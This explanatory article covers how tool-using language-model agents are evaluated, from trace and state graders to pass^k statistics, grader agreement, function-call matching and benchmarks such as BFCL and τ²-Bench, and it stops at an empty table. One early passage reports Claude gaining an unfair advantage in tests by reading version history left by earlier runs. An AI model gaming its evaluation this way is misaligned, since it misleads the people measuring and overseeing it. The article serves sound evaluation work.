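# How tool-using language-model agents are evaluated: trace grading, tool-call checks, grounding checks and browser testing

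## What an agent test records and what a grader reads

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model only produces text, but it can write a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments (for example, a function that looks up an order, with the order number as its argument). The software runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or the software reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Companies use these agents to serve customers, repair software and operate web browsers.

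An agent changes things outside the conversation, which makes it harder to test than a chatbot that answers a question. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may say at the end of a run that it has booked the flight, but the flight is booked only if the airline's database contains the reservation. The guide calls the final state of the environment the outcome, where the environment is the databases, files and pages the agent can act on. The trace is the full record of the run, including its messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. The agent's report of a booking is therefore part of the trace, while the reservation is part of the outcome. A test that checks only the final message gives the same score to an agent that booked the flight and to one that only said it did.

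"Harness" can refer to either of two pieces of software. The agent harness, or scaffold, runs the loop in which it assembles the text the model reads, carries out the tool calls and determines when to stop. The evaluation harness runs the test. It prepares the environment, gives the agent its task, stores the trace, calls the graders and adds up the scores. Faults in either can distort a result. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier runs. A clean environment for each run would have prevented this.

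A score therefore describes a model and an agent harness together. On *SWE-bench Pro*, a set of software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, solved 45.9% of tasks in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, held the model fixed and found smaller differences between harnesses, from 0 to 8 percentage points, most of them too small to distinguish from zero. However, the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. The harness's effect on model rankings seems to depend on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how similar these rankings remain when the harness changes, with higher values for more similar rankings. Its estimates are 0.852 on one benchmark and 0.151 on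 another, though the second is very uncertain.

### A refund for a lamp

One invented task will serve as the running example. A customer of an online shop asks to return an $80 lamp. The shop's instructions require the agent to verify the customer's identity, look up the order, read the returns policy, issue one refund and confirm it. A good run leaves a trace like this:

| Line | The agent's step | Result |
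|---|---|---|
| 1 | `verify_identity(email, postcode)` | match, customer 118 |
| 2 | `get_order(7731)` | lamp, $80, delivered 12 days ago |
| 3 | `read_policy("returns")` | returns accepted within 30 days; refund reaches the original card within 5 working days |
| 4 | `issue_refund(order=7731, amount=80)` | refund created |
| 5 | Final answer: $80 is going back to the original card and should arrive within 5 working days | run ends |

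The outcome is one new row in the shop's refunds table, for $80, against order 7731.

An agent can make several kinds of mistakes and still give a final answer that looks fine. It might write line 5 without ever making the call in line 4, or make that call twice and pay out $160. A grader can find both errors by checking the refunds table. If the agent skips line 1 and refunds the order at a stranger's request, the table looks normal and only the trace shows the missing step. (Evaluators disagree about how much a missing step should count when the outcome is right.) If the agent does everything else correctly but promises the money by tomorrow, the grader has to compare the answer with the policy in line 3 to find the error.

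### Code, models and people as graders

A code grader is a program with a fixed rule. For the lamp, it might query the refunds table and pass the run if it finds exactly one row, for $80, against the right order. Evaluators call this a state check. Code can also search the trace, for instance to confirm that an identity check came before the refund. Code graders are fast and cheap, and they give the same result each time, but they reject correct work in a form their developers didn't foresee. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on *CORE-Bench*, a benchmark in which agents reproduce published research results. The score alone didn't show that the test was broken, but a researcher found, among other problems, that the grader rejected the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. After repairs to the test and a move to a less restrictive agent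 harness, the score was 95%. Both changes were made together, so the scores don't show how much of the gap was due to the grader.

A model grader, or judge, is a second language model that reads all or part of the trace and scores it, usually against a written list of criteria called a rubric. A judge can decide whether line 5 explains the refund clearly, which no simple rule can do, but it costs more to run than code and may give a different verdict on the same trace the next time. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), which collects practical experience from several government institutes and research groups, reports that judges sometimes start doing the task in the trace instead of grading it, and sometimes report content that isn't there. It recommends marking clearly where the trace begins and ends, and making the judge cite the lines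 it relies on. In one example from the guide, a keyword search for runs in which an agent had refused to cooperate missed many refusals because models phrased them in so many ways, while a judge with four defined categories labelled 99% of a 400-run sample correctly. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, however, and a judge that labels them well may do much worse at deciding, for example, whether a refund complied with a complicated policy.

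Evaluators usually check the other two kinds of grader against human graders. An experienced support manager would spot the missing identity check, and would also notice if the test itself made no sense. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) examines one run of a research agent that produced 13 million tokens, 89% of them in work delegated to 79 sub-agents. No one can read many runs of that length. Dubois and colleagues advise reviewers to read a sample that includes runs that barely passed or failed, as well as successes that took suspiciously few steps. OpenAI's *Agent evals* documentation recommends trace grading, the scoring of the recorded run as well as its end product, for finding errors in an agent's workflow. In practice, a judge does most of that reading and people check a portion of it.

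### Repeated runs

The same agent can refund the lamp correctly in one run and fail in the next. Models normally choose each token by a weighted random draw, and a small early difference can change the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 software issues for agents to resolve. Two runs of one model shared their first 93 tokens, then one continued with a plan to search for a piece of code and the other with a plan to check the source. In the first run, the agent looked inside a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Both runs used a temperature of zero, the parameter that controls the random draw. That should have made them identical, but rounding and the way servers batch requests still introduced differences.

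Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs, testing each configuration of model, harness and temperature ten times. The benchmark score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten, depending on the configuration. They calculate that, at the typical level of noise, an evaluator needs about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent to detect a real improvement of two points, and 36 to detect one point. Smaller tests are noisier. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes an identical rerun of 15 retail tasks that scored 0.867 where the original had scored 0.733. Changing the harness changed one model's score by up to 0.267 on the same tasks. I would hesitate to conclude much from that difference, because it is only four tasks out of 15 and chance alone can change the result on two.

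Two measures describe what repetition reveals. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The second comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where an agent that succeeds only now and then is of little use. If the agent handles the lamp refund correctly 75% of the time and the attempts are independent, then for three attempts:

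- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%
- pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

The 42% holds for a single task with a 75% success rate, but not necessarily for a benchmark that averages 75%, because tasks differ in difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore computes the measure for each task and then averages the results. In the 2024 *τ-bench* results, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of attempts at retail tasks. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives 2%, but the measured pass^8 was about 25%, because the model solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

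With c successes in n runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The corresponding estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). If the agent succeeds in six of eight runs of the lamp task, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three runs consist entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 36%. Cubing 6/8 instead gives 42%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut is too high on average.

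Repeating the same tasks also can't replace testing more tasks. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu obtained a standard error of 0.073 for the average success rate across the wider population of tasks. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 0.025, which understated the uncertainty.

Newer agents still show the gap between occasional and consistent success. On the coding tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents have a pass^3 of zero. On another class, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equals its pass@3 because it succeeded in all three attempts at every task it solved at least once.

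### Measuring the grader

Graders make mistakes as well, and counting them takes a more trustworthy verdict on the same runs. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. (Agent tests fall outside its formal scope, though the network considers many of its practices applicable to them.) Suppose, then, that careful reviewers examine 100 runs of the lamp task, including the refunds table after each one, and conclude that 40 succeeded. The automated grader's verdicts compare with theirs as follows:

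| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run succeeded | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Run failed | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The six failed runs that the grader passes are false positives, and the ten successful runs that it fails are false negatives. The grader and the reviewers agree on 84 of the 100 runs, or 84%. Precision is the share of passes that are real successes, 30 of 36, or 83%. Recall is the share of real successes that the grader passes, 30 of 40, or 75%, so the false negative rate is 25%. The false positive rate is the share of failed runs that the grader passes, 6 of 60, or 10%.

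Which error matters more depends on how the grades are used. A shop deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds unsupervised should worry most about the six failed runs that the grader passed. A developer looking for faults in the agent would waste time on the ten successful runs that it failed. The overall pass rate doesn't show how often the grader was wrong, because the two kinds of error partly cancel. The grader's pass rate is 36%, close to the true 40%, even though it misgraded 16 runs.

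Raw agreement can flatter a grader. One that failed every run without reading it would agree with the reviewers 60% of the time here. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two independent graders would reach by chance if each kept its own overall pass rate:

- chance that both pass a run: 0.40 × 0.36 = 0.144
- chance that both fail it: 0.60 × 0.64 = 0.384
- agreement expected by chance: 0.144 + 0.384 = 0.528
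- kappa = (0.84 − 0.528) / (1 − 0.528) = 0.312 / 0.472 ≈ 0.66

The grader that fails everything gets a kappa of exactly 0.

Researchers don't agree on whether a kappa of 0.66 is good. Medical researchers have used kappa for decades, and they label the same value differently. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures* uses a common scale that classes 0.66 as "substantial" agreement, though it acknowledges that the categories are arbitrary. The scale in *Medical Diagnostic Tests* classes it as only "moderate".

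Kappa also changes with the share of runs that succeed, even if the grader stays the same. If only 100 of 1,000 runs succeed on a harder task and the error rates from the table still hold, the grader passes 75 real successes and 90 failures. Agreement rises to 88.5%, but kappa falls to about 0.50 and precision to 45%. This is one reason *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing kappa values across studies. A grader's false positive and false negative rates are a better guide than kappa to how it will behave on a new set of tasks, provided that the new runs are about as hard to judge as the old ones.

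All of these figures depend on the reviewers' verdicts. One careful person can settle whether a refund exists, but Dubois and colleagues call for several raters on matters such as tone, where people will disagree. They also advise checking runs that the grader did not flag, because a sample drawn only from its detections can't include anything it missed. Replacing the reviewers with a second judge model doesn't ensure correct verdicts. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement between models is evidence that a label is stable, but two judges that both overlook the missing identity check will still agree.

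## Whether the agent made the right tool calls

The fourth line of the lamp run is the tool call `issue_refund(order=7731, amount=80)`. The call must meet several conditions to be correct, and an agent can fail any one of them while meeting the rest.

| What must hold | A call that breaks it | What a grader needs to notice |
|---|---|---|
| The function exists | `refund_order(order=7731)`, when the shop has no such function | The list of functions |
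| The arguments fit the schema | `issue_refund(order=7731, amount="eighty")` | The schema |
| It is the right function | `issue_store_credit(order=7731, amount=80)` | The customer's request |
| The values mean what the customer meant | `issue_refund(order=7713, amount=80)` | The request and the order's details |
| It follows the calls it depends on | `issue_refund` before `verify_identity` | The trace and the shop's instructions |
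| The request needed a call | `issue_refund`, when the customer only asked how long refunds take | The request |

A schema is a machine-readable description of a function that gives the names and types of its arguments and marks the required ones. Using only the schemas, a program can reject a call to a function that doesn't exist, or an amount written as a word, before anything runs. But a refund on someone else's order, 7713 instead of 7731, fits the schema because both order numbers are integers. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to pick the cheapest adequate model for each tool call, gives a costlier example from share trading. If the user wants to buy 150 shares, a call that sells 150 and a call that buys 1,500 each differ from the correct call in only one argument.

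Evaluators disagree about how heavily to penalize malformed calls. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) has a model repair broken syntax before scoring, so its score mostly reflects which functions and arguments the tested model chose. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) gives an entry no credit if the agent's command raises a syntax error. The stricter rule is closer to real use, since software can't run a malformed call unless its harness repairs the call first.

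### Matching by syntax tree

To judge the function and its values, a grader needs something to compare them with. The usual choice is a reference call that the test's makers wrote in advance. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, introduced a way to make this comparison with abstract syntax trees. An abstract syntax tree is a structured representation of code that leaves out spacing and punctuation. For the lamp refund, the tree has the function's name at the top and one branch for each argument, which ends in a value. The comparison runs as follows:

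1. The grader parses the agent's text into a tree. Text that doesn't parse fails.
2. It compares the function's name with the name in the reference, and the two must be identical.
3. It checks the argument names, so a call without `order` fails.
4. It checks the type of each value. `amount="80"` is a string where the schema requires a number.
5. It looks up each value in a list of accepted answers. If the refund function also took a reason, the list might accept both "changed mind" and "no longer wanted".

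*Reasoning through Exploration* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a request needs several calls, one bad call fails the whole item.

Comparing strings would reject some correct calls and accept some wrong ones. An exact comparison rejects `issue_refund(amount=80, order=7731)` because the arguments come in a different order, although the call does the same thing. A looser search for the words "issue_refund", "7731" and "80" accepts `issue_refund(order=80, amount=7731)`, which would refund $7,731 on order 80. The tree records which argument each value belongs to, so the grader accepts the first call and rejects the second. One of the models that Hao and colleagues trained swapped two arguments like this.

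Syntax-tree matching still rejects some calls that do the same thing as the reference. Agarwal and colleagues found a case where a model called `top_players_by_matchmaking(limit=50)` and the reference added `page=0`. Zero is the documented default, so the two calls are equivalent, but BFCL's checker marked the model's call wrong for a missing argument. It also rejected a book search because its two keywords were in the reverse order, and a date written as "15 June" where the reference had "15th June".

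Agarwal and colleagues wrote a more tolerant checker and ran it and BFCL's checker on the same outputs from GPT-5.3-chat. On 2,351 single-turn BFCL entries, their checker accepted 67 that BFCL's rejected and rejected 6 that BFCL's accepted, which raised the model's score from 84.1% to 86.7%. The gap was far larger on tests BFCL's checker was not built for. On *xLAM-60K*, a set of 60,000 function-calling examples, the score rose from 17.4% to 82.3%. Much of that difference comes from software faults. For example, BFCL's checker didn't recognise the standard type name for a nested object, so it failed the entry even when the agent's call was identical to the reference.

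A more tolerant checker may also accept wrong calls. When two multi-word strings still differ after clean-up, the newer checker accepts them if a small language model rates their similarity at 0.85 or higher. It might therefore accept "16 June" in place of "15 June", even though the booking would be for the wrong day. Agarwal and colleagues checked their program with unit tests, a manual review of random entries and a model judge, but the 67 and the 6 are still disagreements between two programs. The next section covers how often experts disagree with BFCL, which is a separate measurement.

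The reference call can also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed *ConFETTI*, a set of 506 function-calling entries drawn from human-written conversations, and corrected the reference call in 71 of them (14%). In one, the user asked for the balance of a savings account but the reference call used the checking account number, so an agent that followed the request would have failed. They also reworded 86 requests, nearly all because the reference call contained a date that nobody could have inferred, such as 25 December 2023 for a flight when the user hadn't given a year. A person reviewed only the reference calls that a model had flagged as suspect, so the 14% excludes any errors the model missed.

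### The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard

A BFCL item consists of a request, one or more function schemas and a reference answer. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a version of the test in a public library of AI evaluations, gives a complete example. The user describes a die that lands on six 60% of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The schema describes `calc_binomial_probability`, which requires two integers, `n` and `k`, and a decimal, `p`. The reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. The model only has to work out which number in the request belongs to which argument, not calculate the probability.

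Because the grader can check a call's structure without running the function, Patil and colleagues could extend the benchmark to thousands of functions. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind the benchmark, describes four versions in *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page of the software package that runs the test. The first version covered single calls and parallel calls, which are several independent calls in one reply. The second added functions contributed by companies and open-source projects, and the third added conversations with several turns. The fourth and current version, announced in July 2025, adds web search, memory management and a test of how sensitive a model is to changes of format.

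Some parts are scored without syntax trees. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes how the third version is scored. In the multi-turn part, the grader compares a simulated environment, such as a file system, and the model's responses with a reference after every turn. A single failed comparison fails the entry. Another part offers functions that don't fit the request, and the model passes if it makes no call. A model that produces nothing useful can do well there by accident, so a high score on this part means little without a good score on requests that do need a call.

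Single calls are now fairly easy for good models, but long conversations are not. In the sample that Agarwal and colleagues used to test their system, eight models from 2025 and 2026 got 86% to 96% of the single-turn items right, but only 39% to 77% of the multi-turn ones. Some low scores reflect how a model usually makes calls more than its ability. Hao and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 88.5% on one group of single-turn items and zero on every group that requires parallel calls. The most likely explanation is that o3 makes its calls one at a time. In a real harness, it would usually get another turn and make the remaining calls.

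*Notation Matters* (2026), which compares ways of writing tool descriptions, describes BFCL as the most reproducible of its four benchmarks because a fixed program checks the calls, without a judge. Scoring in *UniACE* (2026) is less reproducible because it gives BFCL's rules to a judge as instructions. The judge may accept some differences of type, such as a number written as a string.

### Telling a wrong tool from a wrong argument

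A single verdict per item doesn't show a developer what to fix. An agent that picks the wrong function may need clearer tool descriptions, while one that picks the right function but fills in the wrong date needs a different fix.

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores the choice of tools separately from their arguments. It has 5,670 requests, built around 1,228 working tools from a public marketplace in areas such as travel, finance and music. Each request comes with a reference list of calls, from about three to ten or more. Exact match measures whether the agent used the same tools as the reference, by name only. Inclusion is the share of the reference tools that the agent called. A third score, usage, compares the arguments. A lamp run that skips `read_policy` and does everything else right gets 0 for exact match and 0.75 for inclusion.

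Many of the requests come in two wordings, one explicit and one that only hints at what is needed, such as "hotels with good record" for hotels sorted by review score. When the wording changed from explicit to indirect, Claude 4's exact-match score fell from 0.846 to 0.445, while its usage score fell only from 0.839 to 0.794. The drop came mainly from failing to work out which tools the request called for, and a single combined score would not have shown this. Across models, exact match also fell as the reference list grew, most steeply between three and five tools.

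These results include no separate score for call order. Order matters in the sequential requests, where each tool's output supplies the next tool's input. For example, the agent looks up a city, uses the result to find a hotel, and uses that to get the hotel's details. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.851 on explicit requests with independent calls and 0.807 on sequential ones, and He and colleagues attribute the drop to the dependencies. The evidence for this is thin, because Kimi K2 scored slightly higher on the sequential requests (0.821 against 0.815) and the two groups of requests were also built differently.

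Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *PluginEval*, go further and give each failed request exactly one label. Their test has 3,000 requests in Chinese, of which 2,500 need tool calls and 500 are traps that resemble them but don't call for the tool in question. They divide the agent's task into three decisions: whether the request needs a tool, whether a given tool is relevant, and whether the request contains enough information to fill in the arguments. If information is missing, the agent should make no call.

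The grader first matches the agent's calls to the reference calls by exact tool name. If a tool appears only in the reference, the grader counts one missed call and doesn't count the absent arguments as further errors. In the lamp task, an agent that calls `issue_store_credit` has missed `issue_refund`, which counts as one error. If either call in a matched pair has no arguments, the grader sets the pair aside. For the remaining pairs, a judge model decides whether the arguments mean the same thing. It can accept an alias or a different number format, but not a range of dates where the reference has a single day.

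| Model | All tools and arguments right | Missed a tool | Wrong argument | Wrong argument, among requests with no missed tool | Called a tool on a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.6% | 14.0% | 18.5% | 21.4% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 17.7% | 17.4% | 21.1% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.9% | 18.3% | 18.8% | 23.0% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.8% | 24.3% | 20.9% | 27.6% | 24.2% |
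| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 33.7% | 17.1% | 25.8% | 33.2% |

Xu and colleagues report all of these figures except those in the fifth column, which are calculated from theirs by division. GPT-5.4 missed a tool in a third of the requests, and those requests never reached the comparison of arguments. Among the requests that did, it got an argument wrong 25.8% of the time, more often than every other model except Qwen3, even though Xu and colleagues note that it has the lowest rate of argument errors across all requests. The fifth column is a better guide than the fourth to how well a model fills in arguments, but the comparison is rough because the models did not all reach this stage on the same requests.

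The totals also depend heavily on the mix of requests. The five models got 74.5% to 93.9% of the easy requests right and 2.8% to 10.8% of the hard ones. When Xu and colleagues raised the share of easy requests from 40% to 60%, every model's success rate rose by 15 to 21 percentage points.

Three reviewers audited 300 of the judge's labels. They confirmed every missed or unnecessary call, as expected, since those labels depend on tool names. They confirmed 88% to 93% of the argument errors, so about one in ten of those may not be an error. Checking existing labels, as the reviewers did, tends to produce more agreement than labelling the cases from scratch.

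### Checking a call before it runs

All of these methods grade a call after the agent has written it, usually long after. Some errors can be detected before the call runs, because the call depends on something about the environment that is false. For example, if the shop has no order 7713, a quick lookup would show that a refund against it can't work.

Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) built such a check for coding agents in *StateMirror*. They first studied 4,398 runs containing about 121,000 calls and found 9,595 calls that assumed something false, such as a file that didn't exist. These calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. When an agent recovered from one, it typically needed three extra steps and 22,400 tokens. Wrong assumptions about files and folders made up 43% of the cases, wrong assumptions about Python modules and the names inside them made up 42%,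 and calls that broke a tool's schema made up 13%.

StateMirror reads the proposed call, along with any script it would run, and lists the conditions that have to hold. It then checks each condition against the actual files, installed packages and tool signatures without changing anything. For example, a script containing `from dvc import DVC` requires a package named `dvc` that defines `DVC`. In one real case, the package existed but didn't define `DVC`, and StateMirror could warn the agent before the script crashed. In another, an agent wrote `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200` to search lines 100 to 1200. The tool's signature allows only a search term and an optional file name, so the tool would treat "100" as a file name, and no such file existed. When StateMirror can't determine whether a condition holds, it lets the call through.

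Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 calls from failed runs, which annotators had labelled by hand:

| | StateMirror warns | StateMirror is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Call assumes something false | 1,011 | 390 |
| Call does not | 64 | 1,043 |

StateMirror has a precision of 0.940 and a recall of 0.722, which gives an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.817. The best of three judge models that saw a summary of the same files reached an F1 of 0.604 and took a median of 18 seconds per call, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for StateMirror. A cruder rule, which raised a warning whenever a call made any checkable assumption, had an F1 of 0.728. It scored higher than the judges because it caught nearly every bad call, but it also flagged 995 of the 1,107 good ones.

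More than half of the calls in this test were bad, which makes precision look higher than it would in ordinary use, where bad calls are much rarer. In a live trial, which gives better evidence of precision, StateMirror gave 50 warnings over 3,829 calls, and 46 of the calls it warned about failed as soon as they ran. Recall is weaker. It was only 0.532 on bad calls from runs that ended in success, mainly because many of those calls depended on things that exist only while a program is running, such as temporary files.

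Agents corrected 95 of 100 bad calls when they saw a warning. In 79 tasks where StateMirror blocked a bad call, the agent took 15.8% less time and used 11.8% fewer tokens than when the call went ahead, but it solved 48 of the tasks either way. This kind of check also can't detect whether a call is what the user wanted. If the agent makes a call on order 7713, and that order exists but is for another customer's lamp, the call's assumptions about the environment all hold and the check won't block it.

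### One reference list and several good runs

There are good reasons to compare an agent's calls with a reference list. It is as cheap and consistent as other code graders, and it shows which call was wrong. It also needs no working copy of the tools, which matters when a test covers thousands of functions and many of them are private or would move real money. A correct final answer is weak evidence of correct calls because, as He and colleagues point out, a model can sometimes answer from memory after calling the wrong tool.

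The main objection is that a task can have several good solutions, while the list contains only one. In the lamp task, the three calls before the refund can be made in six sequences, but a strict list accepts only one. If the shop also forbids opening an order before the customer has proved their identity, three sequences remain valid. An exact comparison would also fail an agent that looked up the order twice, even though this wastes only a second and does no harm.

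The results of *TRAJECT-Bench* suggest that agents do sometimes reach a right answer without calling the reference tools. On explicit requests with independent calls, Claude 4 gave the right final answer 90.5% of the time but matched the reference tools only 84.6% of the time. In at least 5.9% of requests, therefore, the judge accepted the answer even though the tools didn't match. Some of those runs may have found another valid route and others may have relied on memory, but the scores don't distinguish the two. He and colleagues also removed duplicate tools so that each task would have one clear solution. This makes the reference list fairer within their test, but a company whose systems offer three ways to find an order can't assume its own list would be as fair.

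A grader doesn't have to require calls in the order listed. BFCL, for example, ignores the order of parallel calls. But order matters when one call changes something the next relies on, such as moving to a folder and then opening a file in it. For tasks of this kind, Agarwal and colleagues compare the agent's calls with the reference calls position by position. One harmless extra call at the start then shifts all the later ones out of position, so a single difference looks like many errors. *PluginEval* avoids this by matching calls by tool name first, but it ignores order altogether.

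For the lamp, a better rule states only the dependencies. Somewhere before `issue_refund`, the trace must contain a `verify_identity` call that returned a match, and the matched customer must own the order. Everything else about the sequence is up to the agent. The rule has to look at the result as well as the call, because an agent that runs the identity check, gets "no match" and issues the refund anyway has made every call on the list. (Whether the rest of the path deserves a grade too is a question for a later section.)

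A test can fairly require a call when the task or the instructions make it necessary and nothing else could do its job. The identity check qualifies because the shop's instructions require it, the agent has no other way to know who is writing, and the refunds table looks the same whether or not the agent makes it. A price lookup before a share purchase also qualifies. In the example from Agarwal and colleagues, the user asks to buy at the current market price. An agent that skips the lookup has to make up a price, and it places the order at $557.23 when the price is $457.23.

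Requiring a particular call is unfair when the agent already has the information the call would return. If the shop had put its returns policy in the agent's instructions, for example, a run should not fail because the agent didn't call `read_policy`. It is also unfair to require one of two tools that return the same record, or an argument the user never supplied, such as the missing year in the *ConFETTI* flight example. In that case the agent should ask the user for the year, but a check against a reference list that contains only the finished call would count the question as a failure.

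## Whether the calls changed what they should have changed

A state check, such as the query of the refunds table in the lamp task, depends only on the environment at the end of the run, not on the calls that led to it, so it can disagree with a call check in either direction. The call `issue_refund(order=7731, amount=80)` matches the reference exactly, but if the payment provider declines it because the customer's card has expired, no money moves and the table stays empty. That run passes the call check but fails the state check. The reverse can happen if the shop also has a function called `process_return`, which restocks the lamp and creates the refund itself. An agent that calls `process_return(7731)` leaves the right row in the table but fails the call check, because the reference list contains only `issue_refund`.

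State checks concentrate on calls that can do damage, such as a second refund on the same order. A second lookup leaves the database unchanged. A regression in *SABER* (2025) on three models' τ-bench runs found that each additional deviation in state-changing calls cut the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. Part of this effect comes from τ-bench's scoring, which decides success largely by comparing databases, and read-only calls can't change a database.

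### Hashes, fields and conditions

The strictest kind of state check compares the whole database with the one a correct run would have produced. The grader runs the reference calls on a fresh copy of the shop's data, writes out the resulting tables as text in a fixed order, and uses a hash function to turn that text into a short string. It then writes out and hashes the agent's final database in the same way and compares the two strings. If the databases differ by even one character, the strings will almost certainly differ.

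For the lamp refund, the hashes match only if the agent's run adds the same refund row as the reference and leaves every other row alone. An agent that also changed the customer's address would rightly fail. But if the refund row has a field for the reason, an agent that wrote "changed mind" would also fail if the reference run wrote "no longer wanted", and the mismatch doesn't show which difference caused it. Hashing works only if exactly one end state is right, so Yao and colleagues tried to write each τ-bench task that way. If a simulated customer's instructions left out the payment method, for example, different runs could send the money to different accounts and all be correct. To find such gaps, they ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks it rarely or never solved.

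A test that checks only selected fields is less strict. It might require exactly one refund for order 7731, with an amount of 80 and the original card as the destination, and ignore everything else. Runs with either reason then pass, but so does a run in which the agent also refunded another customer's order, because the test doesn't check that row.

Evaluators can also write conditions for each tool that changes something:

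| Condition | For `issue_refund(order=7731, amount=80)` |
|---|---|
| Precondition, which must hold before the call | Order 7731 belongs to the verified customer, arrived at most 30 days ago and has no refund yet |
| Postcondition, which must hold after it | The refunds table has exactly one row for order 7731, for $80, to the original card |
| Frame condition: nothing else changed | Every other row in the refunds, orders and customers tables is the same as before the call |

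Computer scientists write a precondition P and a postcondition Q for a tool t as {P} t {Q}, which means that if P holds and t runs, Q holds afterwards. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) checks these conditions while the agent is working, blocking a call whose precondition fails and discarding a result that breaks the postcondition. A grader can check them after the run if the harness saved the state before and after each call. The final database isn't enough to check the precondition, because it doesn't show what was true before the refund. A frame condition can list fields that are allowed to change, such as the reason for the refund, so that it accepts unexpected wording in that field and still rejects the changed address.

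All of these checks need a working copy of the shop, which takes a lot of effort to build. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* proposes having a language model infer the final state from the trace instead. This removes the need for a simulated database but reintroduces the errors of a model grader. For example, if a tool reports a refund that it never made, the model has no database table to check the report against.

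### How τ²-Bench scores a run

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended τ-bench to tasks in which the customer has to act as well. As before, a second language model plays the customer. In the new telecom tasks, this simulated customer has a phone with its own tools, and the agent has to talk the customer through turning off airplane mode because it can't reach the phone itself. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and 114 telecom tasks, and each task uses some of five checks:

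| Check | What it tests | How it might look for the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Database | The final database equals the reference database | One new refund row and no other change |
| Communication | Required text appears in the agent's messages | "5 working days" |
| Status assertion | A function tests one condition in the final state | Order 7731 has the status "refunded" |
| Action match | Every reference call appears in the trace | `issue_refund(order=7731, amount=80)` |
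| Natural-language assertion | A statement about the conversation is true | The agent explained where the money would go |

In the airline and retail tasks, a run passes only if it satisfies both the database check and the communication check, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026). Both checks come from the original τ-bench, which scores each as 0 or 1 and multiplies the results, so a run that fails either check scores 0. In one of its retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and asks how much two options would save. The agent passes if the return is its only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

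The communication check is crude because it searches for a string of characters. If the required text is "5 working days", an agent that writes "five working days" fails, while one that writes "15 working days" passes.

Telecom tasks use only status assertions. Barres and colleagues built the tasks from small faults, each with a function that causes the fault, one that repairs it and one that tests the result. For one fault, these functions turn airplane mode on, turn it off and test whether the phone has service. They combined the faults into 2,285 tasks and selected 114. A program confirmed that each task's assertions hold once every repair is complete and that the task isn't solved before then, so an agent that does nothing can't pass.

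### An audit of four benchmarks

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (July 2026), Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues reported how often the official verdicts of four benchmarks matched those of experts. They ran Kimi K2.6 on τ²-Bench's retail tasks and MiniMax M2.7 on the other three benchmarks. Two of those three, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, test agents on large collections of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to software. Three experts reviewed 496 runs, including the tool results and state changes, and decided whether each run had achieved what the user wanted.

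| Benchmark | Method of grading | Runs | Disagreements with experts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
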